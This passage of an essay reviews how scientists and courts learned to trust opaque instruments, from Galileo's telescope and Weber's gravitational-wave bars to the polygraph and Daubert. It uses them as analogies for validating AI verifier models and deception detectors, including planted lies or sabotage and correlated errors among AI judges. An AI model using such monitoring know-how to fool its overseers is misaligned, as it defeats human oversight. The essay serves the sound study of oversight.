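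The organisers call these rules experiments, and the video is an imperfect test. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the presentation, and someone could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, like one of Goldman's coached witnesses. Reviewers watching a recording also cannot interrupt with a question.

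## How scientists came to trust instruments, and when they were wrong to

Scientists had to use instruments to learn what was in the sky, in a drop of blood or in a hot furnace, often for decades before anyone could explain how the instruments worked. No certificate can show that Jupiter has moons, and scientists had no ground truth to check their readings against. The readings also contained artefacts, which are features that come from the instrument or from preparing the sample rather than from the thing under study.

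### Galileo's telescope

Galileo first pointed his telescope at Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and saw three bright points beside it, which he took for stars. Over the next few nights they changed position but stayed close to the planet. By 11 January he had concluded that they orbited Jupiter, and two days later he found a fourth. In March he announced the discovery in a short book, *Sidereus Nuncius*.

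Nobody could travel to Jupiter to check what Galileo reported, but people had already tried telescopes on things they could reach. Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* describes a foreign craftsman who offered a telescope to the Venetian Senate in August 1609 and let people look through it but not inside it. They tried it from the bell tower of St Mark's, as they did Galileo's a few days later. Anyone who doubted what it showed could walk or sail to the place and look.

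These trials did not show whether a telescope that was accurate over a few miles would also be accurate when pointed at the sky. In April 1610 Galileo spent two nights in Bologna showing Jupiter's moons to the mathematician Giovanni Magini and others. Magini's assistant, Martin Horky, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but badly on the sky, where single stars appeared double. Biagioli thinks Horky was probably right about the stars, since early telescopes gave double images, coloured fringes and blurred edges. Someone who had just seen one star as two could reasonably suspect that the moons were artefacts too.

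Horky later published an attack on Galileo that mentions two spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second. Galileo's log matches this account on both nights, so the two men saw the same spots but disagreed about what caused them.

Observations over more nights could have settled whether the moons were real. A few dots on one evening might be anything, but *Sidereus Nuncius* gave more than sixty arrangements of the moons over 44 nights, all close to a single line through Jupiter. The Roman mathematician Luca Valerio argued in 1611 that the same glass, pointed the same way at the same planet, could not by itself put three stars to the west on one evening and a different number on another. Galileo offered 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around others. The moons' distances and periods also turned out to fit a law that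 Kepler did not publish until 1619, so nobody could have built it into the lenses.

Other astronomers were slow to gather such evidence, partly because Galileo made it hard. Biagioli argues that Galileo worried less about disbelief than about competitors who might use a good telescope to make the next discovery. In his book, Galileo told readers that they needed a magnification of at least twenty, but not how to grind the lenses. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, but not to Kepler, who had publicly supported him that spring without being able to see the moons and who begged for a telescope in August. Galileo guarded his telescope so closely at demonstrations that Horky had to take a cast of its main lens in secret.

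Others confirmed Galileo's sighting of Jupiter's moons without his direct help. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in optics or astronomy, saw them in May through a telescope he had built himself, so his observations tested Galileo's honesty, eyesight and instrument. Kepler saw them in late August and early September, but he used a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne, so his observations tested only Galileo's honesty and eyesight.

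According to Ledvoňová (2016), in *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* ("I Am Now the Starry Messenger"), the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome took longest to confirm the moons, and their confirmation mattered most to the Catholic world. Their first telescope was too poor to show the moons. Their leader, Christoph Clavius, supposedly joked that someone would have to build a telescope that first made the four stars and then showed them. By late November they had better telescopes, including one from Santini, and could see the points of light, but Clavius still wasn't sure that these were planets. He confirmed the discovery on 17 December, after more than two further weeks of regular observation.

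The Jesuits were not followers of Copernicus and had little reason to want Jupiter's moons to exist, so their word was valuable to people who could not check for themselves. Mark Welser, a German correspondent of Galileo's, had refused to believe in the moons despite Galileo's repeated assurances, but changed his mind when the Jesuit astronomer Clavius did.

### Choosing a thermometer without a true one

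People could check a telescope by comparing its view of a distant church with the church itself, but they had no such comparison for thermometers. They could feel that one bath was hotter than another, but not that it was exactly twice as far above freezing.

Instrument makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at both ends, because the makers had set them to, and disagreed in between. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, gives these readings:

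| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. It arises when someone must infer a quantity they cannot observe directly, here temperature, from one they can, here the height of a liquid. The inference needs a law relating height to temperature. Testing that law would require knowing the temperature by some other means, and the only other means is another thermometer with the same problem.

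The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. The mixture should be exactly halfway between, which was 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc declared mercury nature's gift to thermometer makers.

The test assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that they must be cooler. Both relied on theories that treated heat as a fluid called caloric. Pierre-Simon Laplace used another version of caloric theory to argue that the air thermometer gave true temperatures. Physicists later abandoned caloric, so anyone who had chosen a thermometer because of one of these theories would have lost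 their reason to trust it.

In 1847 Victor Regnault, a French experimenter, published a test for thermometers that needed almost no theory. He required a type of thermometer to be comparable, meaning that all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same conditions, since two that give different temperatures for the same oil bath cannot both be right.

Regnault found that mercury thermometers gave different readings at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so he decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

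Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, but he still needed them to build his air thermometers. Some of the air sat in narrow tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers. Chang defends this limited use because the tubes held little air and stayed in a range where mercury is fairly reliable, and because any serious error would have made the finished air thermometers disagree with each other.

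Comparability could not prove that air thermometers were right, because all thermometers of one type might agree perfectly and share the same error. Regnault also tried a thermometer filled with a different gas, which read about three degrees lower than the air thermometer at 320 degrees. If several types had each been consistent but disagreed with the others, the test could not have chosen between them, and if every type had failed, there would have been no thermometer left to use. A reviewer can apply the same test to a verifier model by running the model on several rewordings of one transcript, but the test has the same limits there.

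Chang's answer to the wider problem is epistemic iteration, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which can then correct the first. The earliest standard for temperature was touch. People accepted simple thermometers because they rose when things felt hotter, but later trusted them over touch when the two conflicted. For example, if someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermometer shows a single temperature. People then refined the simple thermometer by adding numbered scales, which Regnault later refined. In the 1850s, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) and James Joule used a new theory of heat to show how close air thermometers came to an absolute scale.

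People accept a new standard because it is more precise, more consistent, or works over a wider range than the old one, while still agreeing with most of what the old one showed. The old standard doesn't prove that the new one is true, and the method can fail if the first standard is badly wrong in a way that each later one inherits. An overseer who lets a verifier model overrule the human labels it learned from takes a similar step and needs a comparable reason, such as evidence that the model's verdicts predict later failures better than the labels do.

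### Seeing the same thing by unrelated means

In 1800 Xavier Bichat, a French founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher of science Ian Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible, because the lenses of the time focused red and blue light at different points, so a sharp image in one colour lay on top of a smear in another. As late as the 1860s, scientists seriously debated whether certain globules, which were in fact artefacts of the microscope, were part of living matter.

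Better theory played only a small part in making microscopes trustworthy. The German physicist Ernst Abbe did not explain how they work until 1873. The image depends on diffraction, the bending of light around fine detail, but users had assumed that microscopes worked much more like ordinary vision. Much of what they concluded from their microscopes was right even though their theory was wrong. Hacking concludes that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one.

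Hacking's main example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Blood platelets seen under a low-powered electron microscope have small dark dots, called dense bodies. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to show that the dots were artefacts of the electron beam rather than something in the blood. The researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed the same squares with a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of photographs, and within five minutes Skaer knew they were not artefacts.

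An electron beam and a fluorescent dye work by almost unrelated physical processes. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same pattern of dots and the dots were not in the cell. This agreement is stronger than Regnault's, because two air thermometers can share an error that comes from air. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, by the philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin, points out that scientists still need a theory of light to say that two microscopes differ in the relevant way.

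Microscopists also interfere with what they look at. They push a glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and watch fluid ooze from the tip inside the cell. If they see the expected effect where they caused it, they have reason to trust both the image and the instrument.

None of this removes the distinction that another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, drew between telescopes and microscopes. He held that accepting a scientific theory means believing only what it implies about things people can observe. Jupiter's moons count as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a platelet does not because nobody can shrink to its size. On this view, a microscope may be extremely useful, but its users need not believe its pictures show real structures.

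Hacking replies with the example of the lettered grid. Someone draws the grid in ink at a readable size, shrinks it photographically, and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but a dozen kinds of microscope show the same squares and letters. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the disc has the shape of a grid, because people made it that way.

A sceptic can point out that the argument is partly circular, because Hacking says people know the manufacturing process is reliable from checking its results with microscopes. This circularity matters less than it seems, because the manufacturer can stop shrinking the grid while the letters are still readable with the naked eye, and compare that view with a microscope's. The sceptic can still refuse to extend the comparison to smaller sizes. Hacking also grants that someone could accept everything seen through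 a light microscope as observable and keep the rest of van Fraassen's philosophy.

Few overseers need to settle that dispute, but van Fraassen's distinction matters for what they ask a detector to find. A flagged transcript is like Jupiter's moons because someone could observe it directly, in this case by reading it. A model's intention to deceive is more like the platelet, because an overseer may never be able to observe it except through instruments, and so could not check it directly if the instruments disagreed.

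### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity predicts gravitational waves, tiny disturbances in space that alternately stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium bars weighing about one and a half tons. Crystals on each bar turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Traffic, heat and many other things can also shake a bar, so Weber used two, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, and looked for moments when both signals jumped.

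Some jumps coincide by chance. Weber estimated how many by shifting one record in time and comparing the records again. A passing wave could not produce coincidences between the shifted records, so he took the extra coincidences in the unshifted ones as his signal. In 1969 he reported about seven events a day. Franklin (2010) notes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that this was about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from calculations using general relativity.

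Six other groups looked for gravitational waves and found none. Weber criticised all six experiments, and according to Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, some of Weber's critics also found fault with five of them. The failed replications therefore didn't end the dispute by themselves.

Problems in Weber's analysis did more damage. Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974) prints a letter from Richard Garwin of IBM, followed by Weber's reply. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found an error in Weber's computer program. The program divided the recordings into stretches of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second slots. If one bar jumped in the first or last slot of a stretch, the program wrongly matched that jump with the other bar's next one. This error produced nearly all the apparent coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass examined.

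Weber had also reported a surplus of coincidences between his bar and Douglass's. His group had assumed that both laboratories used the same clock time, but one recorded Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matched events had happened about four hours apart. No single gravitational wave could have caused both events in a match, since it would travel between the laboratories in a small fraction of a second.

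Garwin suspected that Weber's group had kept adjusting its analysis until a surplus of coincidences appeared. Garwin's colleague James Levine tested the possible effect of such adjustments on two streams of random numbers, which contained no signal. He cut them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each stream, or nine combinations per segment. Keeping the best combination for each segment produced 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, a surplus six times the normal random variation. Particle physicists had met a similar problem in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they raised their usual standard for announcing a new particle after someone pointed out how many graphs they drew each year.

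Weber replied that his group had corrected the program and published the results, and that the tape still showed eight events a day. He added that other laboratories had at first made larger errors with the same tape, and that he had not claimed the Rochester result in a published paper. Garwin's bar had a tenth the mass of Weber's smallest bar, and Weber thought it one of the least sensitive in operation. In 1976 he published data in which the surplus persisted across a wide range of thresholds.

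### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists in this dispute in 1972, and drew from it an argument he later called the experimenters' regress. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) starts from the point that experiments take skill nobody can fully write down. A physicist who wants to know whether gravitational waves reach the Earth must build a good detector. The only sure sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result. But whether the right result is a signal or no signal depends on whether the waves reach the Earth, which is what the physicist wanted to find out.

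A second experiment doesn't settle whether the first was right, because someone has to judge whether the second was done well. If the two disagree, each side can blame the other's detector.

The problem disappears when everyone can recognise success. Collins had also studied laboratories that struggled to copy a new type of laser. But according to a passage from Franklin in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, nobody ever doubted whether a particular laser was working. Physicists had no comparable sign of success with gravitational waves.

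Collins argued that physicists could not tell from results who was competent, so they judged each other in other ways. In interviews they mentioned previous collaborations, personality, university prestige, laboratory size and even nationality. Collins traced the end of the dispute, around 1975, to Garwin's publications. Earlier critics had reported that they found nothing, which might have meant only that they had missed something. Garwin said plainly that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper "would have just sunk without trace".

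Feiten points out that people may use reputation to judge an experiment even when better criteria exist, so the interviews do not show that such criteria were missing.

Franklin argues that better criteria existed and that Weber's critics met them. They had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's analyses. Weber thought their method of processing signals was inferior, so they applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They had also calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. Their method detected the pulses, but Weber's did not, whether he or his critics used it. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement even though they followed no formal rule.

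Experimenters can calibrate a detector with a pulse whose arrival time they know exactly. Collins argues that this escapes the regress only if people agree that the pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. One physicist objected that a push on one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar, and built a rotating bar that would act on the detector by gravity. Weber conceded that the critics' method was better for short pulses and argued that the real signals must therefore be longer. He had also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration altogether, but denies ever having claimed that Weber's critics were irrational.

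The critics tested some of these defences. They searched for longer pulses and found none. Ronald Drever's group spent two months sending pulses too weak to detect into a bar, to see whether stored energy would amplify them, and none became detectable. The group then sent in five equal pulses in a row. If the first had released stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but they did not. A determined defender could still have said that a real wave releases the energy and a pulse does not, but by then the defence needed several untested assumptions, compared with one for the critics.

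Franklin adds that this case is unusual, because in most experiments there is little doubt that the calibration signal is a fair stand-in for the real one. At the Large Hadron Collider, calibration and measurement do depend on each other, but Perovic (2017) argues in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that the regress is too crude a description of their connection.

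Collins's argument is most convincing about missed signals. To show that a detector would catch a gravitational wave, experimenters needed a gravitational wave or an accepted substitute for one. False alarms are easier to expose because experimenters can create conditions in which they know there is nothing to find. Weber's critics could show that his methods found signals in random numbers and in coincidences between events four hours apart, where there were no waves to find. They could do this without settling whether real waves existed or what they would do to a bar. Similarly, an overseer can measure a deception detector's false alarms more easily than its misses, because honest statements are much easier to collect than examples of real deception by AI models.

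### Signals secretly removed and secretly planted

Weber's critics exposed his errors after the data had come in, but a covert test can expose errors during an experiment. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter. Many other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect too, judging the brightness by eye in a dark room. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, but the experimenters continued to report the same readings.

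Wood could test the readings without knowing how N-rays worked or what was wrong with the apparatus. The readings stayed the same without an essential part, so they could not depend on it. The observers also counted as part of the instrument, since their expectations were producing the result. Repeating the experiment had not revealed this because other observers had the same expectations.

Physicists searching for gravitational waves later made covert tests routine, but they planted signals instead of removing them. The American observatory LIGO has two detectors, called interferometers, which send laser light along arms four kilometres long and can register a change in length of a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. A few people at LIGO had permission to insert false signals without telling the colleagues who analysed the data. Collins watched two of these tests, which the scientists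 called the Equinox Event and Big Dog. During Big Dog, in 2010, the team drafted a paper announcing a detection before it learned that the signal was false.

A planted signal tests the analysts as well as the detector. They must notice it, rule out other causes, agree on its strength and decide whether to publish, with no way of knowing whether it is real. Weber also had false signals added to his data from time to time, and reported in 1977 that his analysis found them.

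Such tests have the same problem that Collins saw in calibration. The people who design a false signal base it on what they expect a real one to look like, so a team might find every planted signal and still miss a real one of an unexpected kind. Collins also reports that these exercises did not automatically produce agreement, because the analysis rested on assumptions that no calculation could prove. The same limits apply when testers plant known lies or sabotage to test an AI detector.

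On 14 September 2015 LIGO's detectors registered a signal that nobody had planted. Collins, like most of the scientists, at first took it for another false alarm. Three days later he was sure it was real, and the team announced it the following February. He remarks that physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave experiment by its results, as they could with the laser. The regress has ended for later experimenters because they can compare their results with an accepted detection, much as Regnault's successors had a better thermometer.

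### Taking sides without being able to check

Most people who rejected Weber's claims had never built a detector or read his programs. Almassi's *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* argues that this was defensible, and looks for common ground between Collins and Franklin. Experimental evidence alone may not have forced a conclusion, as Collins says, but there were good reasons to trust some of the physicists more than others. Almassi argues that these social reasons can be evidence, and that experts on both sides of a dispute can be reasonable.

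Some of the reasons physicists gave Collins are much better than others. An outsider learns nothing useful about a detector from a physicist's nationality. It is more useful to know that several groups had exchanged data and programs, because doing so gives rivals a chance to find mistakes. Even outsiders who could not follow the analysis could see that the critics had done this, and that Weber had acknowledged a serious error in his program. Goldman thought a novice could use these kinds of evidence.

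Trust of this kind can also lead scientists to ignore opposing arguments. According to Franklin, papers that defended Weber's results in 1976 and 1977 had received seven citations by 1981, and nobody tried to answer their main arguments. If Weber had been right, few people would have noticed. Ignoring him probably did no harm to physics, though, because one group published a search in 1978 that copied his experiment as closely as possible and found nothing.

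Collins has no doubt that gravitational waves exist. Times Higher Education's *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values* quotes him saying he has seen nothing directly and has just heard "a lot of stories from people I trust".

### Checks that left the instrument closed

The most basic check was to compare an instrument with direct observation where the two overlapped. It is the only one of these checks that begins from answers people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later example. Before using a new spectrometer, which splits light into its colours, on an unknown substance, physicists can see whether it reproduces the well-known lines of hydrogen. They can also check that known contamination shows up, such as the lines of an oil in which they had to dissolve the sample. For a verifier model, the overlap is the set of transcripts that people can read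 and judge with confidence. An instrument that passes this check can still fail beyond the overlap, as when the telescope showed Horky double stars after being excellent on everything people could reach.

Microscopists got their strongest evidence when unrelated physical processes gave the same result. Such independent agreement is hard to get from AI judges, because they tend to make the same errors even when different companies built them. An overseer may do better with a method that doesn't use an AI judge. For example, an accusation that a speed test was rigged can be checked with a stopwatch, which is unlikely to produce the same errors as a language model.

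Intervention and planted cases both require the tester to know what they changed. Microscopists could see the needle enter the cell, and Wood had the prism in his pocket. Testers who alter a transcript also know what they changed, but they cannot be sure that an inserted offence looks like one an agent would commit unprompted.

Rival builders checked the maker as well as the instrument. This was possible in 1610 because telescopes were simple. Galileo kept his lens-grinding methods to himself, but a merchant in a city full of glassmakers matched him within two months. Weber's rivals needed large bars, good electronics and several years to build their detectors. A verifier model good enough to judge the strongest AI agents may take more computing power and training data than most outsiders have. Those outsiders would then have to test the developer's own tool, as Kepler had to use one of Galileo's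 telescopes.

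## How courts decide whether to admit evidence from machines

Physicists argued about Weber's detectors for years and could always run another experiment, but a trial has to end in a verdict, and the judge or jurors who reach it may know nothing about the machine that produced the evidence.

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it, and the jury decides how much of it to believe. The procedures that protect both from bad evidence developed around human witnesses, who swear an oath, answer the other side's questions in cross-examination, and can go to prison for lying. These safeguards don't work on machines, so since the 1890s courts have tried several substitutes, which differ mainly in what they let a judge without technical training check.

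### X-rays and the silent witness

Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays reached the newspapers in January 1896, and lawyers began using X-rays almost at once. In Montreal that February, doctors could not find the bullet in Tolson Cunning's leg until an X-ray plate showed where it was. A surgeon removed the bullet, and the plate became evidence at the trial of the man who had shot Cunning. The surgery had confirmed that the plate was right, but in an ordinary injury claim nobody would operate on a patient just to check an X-ray.

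The historian Tal Golan explains in *The Emergence of the Silent Witness* (2004) why X-rays troubled judges. Courts already admitted photographs, but only as illustrations, like maps or drawings. A witness who had seen the scene swore that the photograph was accurate, and the other side could question that witness. No witness could vouch for an X-ray of a living person's thigh in this way, because nobody had seen inside it, and sceptics compared X-rays to photographs of ghosts.

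In December 1896 a Denver judge, Owen LeFevre, admitted X-ray pictures in a suit against a surgeon who had allegedly missed a broken thigh bone. The next year the Tennessee Supreme Court approved the use of an X-ray of a leg broken in an elevator accident without departing from the old rule. The doctor who took the picture had testified that X-rays let him see the overlapping bones with his own eyes, so the picture could count as an illustration of what he saw.

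This was largely a fiction, because the doctor's view depended on the same rays as the picture, and anything that distorted one would distort the other. An X-ray image is a shadow, and its shape changes with the angle of the limb and the position of the tube, so a healthy bone can look deformed. A committee of the American Surgical Association warned in 1900 that the pictures could mislead people without surgical training, though surgeons also had reason to worry about malpractice suits.

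Over the following decades judges stopped requiring a witness who had seen the bone. They admitted X-rays as evidence in their own right if a witness could vouch for the equipment and how the operator had used it, and they let specialists interpret the result. Lawyers call this the silent-witness theory. By 1963 the California Supreme Court was reasoning that if courts admitted X-rays, which nobody could compare with the inside of the body, an ordinary photograph could also prove something that no witness had seen.

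The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, include a version of this approach. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by describing a process and showing that it "produces an accurate result", and the drafters' notes give X-rays as an example. A judge need only find that a reasonable jury could accept that showing.

The rule seems to play a small part in written decisions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found nineteen federal opinions that discussed it between January 2020 and April 2026, and the party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two. Some of the judges still took accuracy seriously. One in Mississippi held that location data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address whether the tracking system was accurate.

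### Frye and the lie detector

In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington for murder. He had confessed and then withdrawn the confession. His lawyers called William Marston, a psychologist who had measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him and had concluded that Frye was truthful in denying the killing. Marston theorized that lying takes conscious effort, which raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and also refused the lawyers' offer to have him repeat the test in front of the jury.

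The jurors would probably have learned very little from the demonstration. They could have watched the readings rise and fall, but they did not know which of Frye's answers were lies. The Venetians who tried a telescope, by contrast, could check it by sailing out to what they had seen.

An appeals court upheld the judge in 1923. It reasoned that it is hard to tell when a scientific technique passes from the experimental to the demonstrable stage. It held that evidence based on a technique is admissible only after the technique has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Marston's test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

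*Frye v. United States* made admission depend on whether specialists in the field generally accepted a technique, so judges did not have to evaluate the science themselves. They could ask witnesses what the field thought, read what its members had published, and leave the technique to people able to examine it. This is close to the deference that Hardwig recommends to laypeople. One drawback is that a sound new technique stays out of court until enough specialists have studied it.

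The answer also depends on whom the judge counts as the field. In a 1997 survey by the psychologists William Iacono and David Lykken, only 36% of the psychophysiologists who replied thought that the most common lie-detector technique was based on sound scientific principles. A survey of people who run such tests for a living would presumably have found more support.

### The polygraph and its missing ground truth

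The modern polygraph records breathing and sweating as well as blood pressure. In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a review called *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. The Department of Energy had asked for the review while the department was using polygraphs to screen employees with access to nuclear secrets.

The reviewers found that in investigations of specific incidents, the test separated liars from truthful people much better than chance, though far from perfectly. They measured its accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies that were good enough to use.

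Screening is much harder because spies are rare. The review imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten are spies, and a test that scores 0.90. The examiner can set it to catch most spies or to spare most loyal employees:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

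Even the 0.89 may overstate the test's accuracy. In laboratory studies, researchers know who is lying because they told some volunteers to commit a mock theft, but the volunteers have little to lose. In real cases people have more to lose, but the truth is usually unknown, so researchers often count someone as guilty if they confessed. Examiners get many confessions by pressing people who have just failed the polygraph.

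Suppose a worthless test fails 50 of 100 guilty suspects at random. Investigators press those 50 to confess, and 20 do. They send the other 50 home. The researcher's file then contains 20 confirmed liars, all of whom failed the test, so the test appears to have caught every liar. The same thing could happen with a verifier model if people investigate only the transcripts it flags and then score it on the misconduct they confirm.

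### Daubert: asking about the method

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts in 1993, although some states still use it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients and found none linking the drug to malformations. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because the scientific community did not generally accept their methods.

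The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules had displaced *Frye*, and that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has undergone peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the field generally accepts it

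None of these is decisive. In 1999 the court extended the judge's duty to technical experts who are not scientists, such as an engineer examining a burst tyre.

Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, sets four requirements. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule's text has also stated that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh.

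A judge using *Daubert* can ask for records such as a validation study or a written protocol, even if the tool is opaque. These are close to Durán's indicators of reliability. But an error rate is easier to find than to interpret. The polygraph, for example, has published error rates, and a judge would have to notice how the researchers chose the guilty suspects to see what was wrong with those rates.

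Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected at the time that the rule did not require judges to become "amateur scientists". He admitted that he did not know what the majority meant by falsifiability, one of its tests, and suspected that other judges would not know either. A survey of 400 state judges, published in 2001 by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, supports his suspicion. Most judges considered falsifiability and error rates useful guides, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of either.

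When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges with no scientific training now had to settle disputes between respected scientists about the scientists' own field. He added an easier question that a judge can answer from dates and invoices, whether the experts had done their research before the lawsuit or for it. The court excluded the families' experts again.

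### Brewer: why a lay judge cannot choose

In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argues that when qualified experts disagree, asking better questions will not give a lay judge or juror a justified way to choose between them. A nonexpert has four ways to choose, and Brewer thinks none of them justifies the choice.

Courts call experts because they cannot assess the science themselves. When the experts disagree, a court can look for contradictions and bad logic, but competent experts on both sides will usually be coherent, and an apparent contradiction may be a technicality. It can also watch how the experts behave on the stand, though a witness can rehearse confidence. The remaining option is to compare credentials, but both experts may have excellent ones, and the court would need another expert to tell it which university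 or society deserves more weight.

Brewer concludes that the choice is arbitrary even when it happens to be right. Because the choice can deprive someone of liberty or property, making it arbitrarily violates what he calls intellectual due process, a person's right to a decision based on adequate reasons. He proposes that whoever has the legal authority to decide a case should also have the scientific competence to do so. Courts could, for example, appoint judges or jurors with scientific training.

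Goldman, whose paper on experts partly responds to Brewer, thinks that novices can sometimes do better than Brewer allows, especially when they can check an expert's track record. This reply is stronger for machines than for human witnesses, because a laboratory can test a program before trial on 500 old cases with known answers, which a court cannot do with a toxicologist. But Brewer's problem returns if the two sides call experts who disagree about whether those cases resemble the one in court. Brewer's remedy also has limits, since a judge trained in chemistry may understand a neural network no better than anyone else.

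### Cheng: asking what the experts believe

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, accepts that lay judges and jurors cannot do what *Daubert* requires of them, and proposes in *The Consensus Rule* (2022) that they defer to the scientific community instead. Jurors in the Bendectin case would decide whether the relevant scientific community believes that the drug causes birth defects, rather than whether it does.

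Cheng's rule resembles *Frye*, but under *Frye* the judge uses general acceptance to decide which experts the jury may hear, and the jury then decides which of them to believe about the science. Under Cheng's rule the jury defers to the expert community on the science as well. A witness with unusual opinions becomes less useful to the side that hired them, because the jury wants to know what other people in the field think. Laypeople can learn this from surveys, review articles and the statements of professional bodies.

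The proposal is strongest where a large field has studied a question for reasons unconnected with any lawsuit. But many tools are best understood by the people who use or sell them. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *People v. Kelly* (1976). The prosecution wanted to identify a caller by a voiceprint, a graph of the sounds in a voice. Its only witness on whether scientists accepted the technique was a police lieutenant who ran a voice-identification unit. The court rejected the evidence because it doubted that someone who had built a career on voiceprints could judge their scientific acceptance impartially.

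A judge can therefore sometimes spot a captured community by asking how its members earn their living, but deciding whose opinion to use instead is harder. People outside the trade may never have studied the tool, and if the people inside all learned it from the same teachers, their agreement adds little, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. The developer of a new AI model may be the only organisation that has tested it, in which case there is no community view to report.

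### Roth: safeguards for machines

Most of these rules concern a person who testifies about a machine. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should also treat some machine outputs as claims whose credibility is in question. When a program reports that a DNA sample probably came from the defendant, a jury that relies on the report is trusting the program much as it would trust a witness.

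The law excludes much hearsay, meaning statements made outside court, because the speaker may have lied, misremembered, misperceived or been unclear, and nobody can cross-examine them. Roth identifies corresponding dangers in machines. A designer can build in a false result, deliberately or not. A program may rest on a wrong assumption, an operator may enter the wrong data, and an output may look more precise than it is. Questioning the programmer in court may not expose these faults, because the programmer may not know about them.

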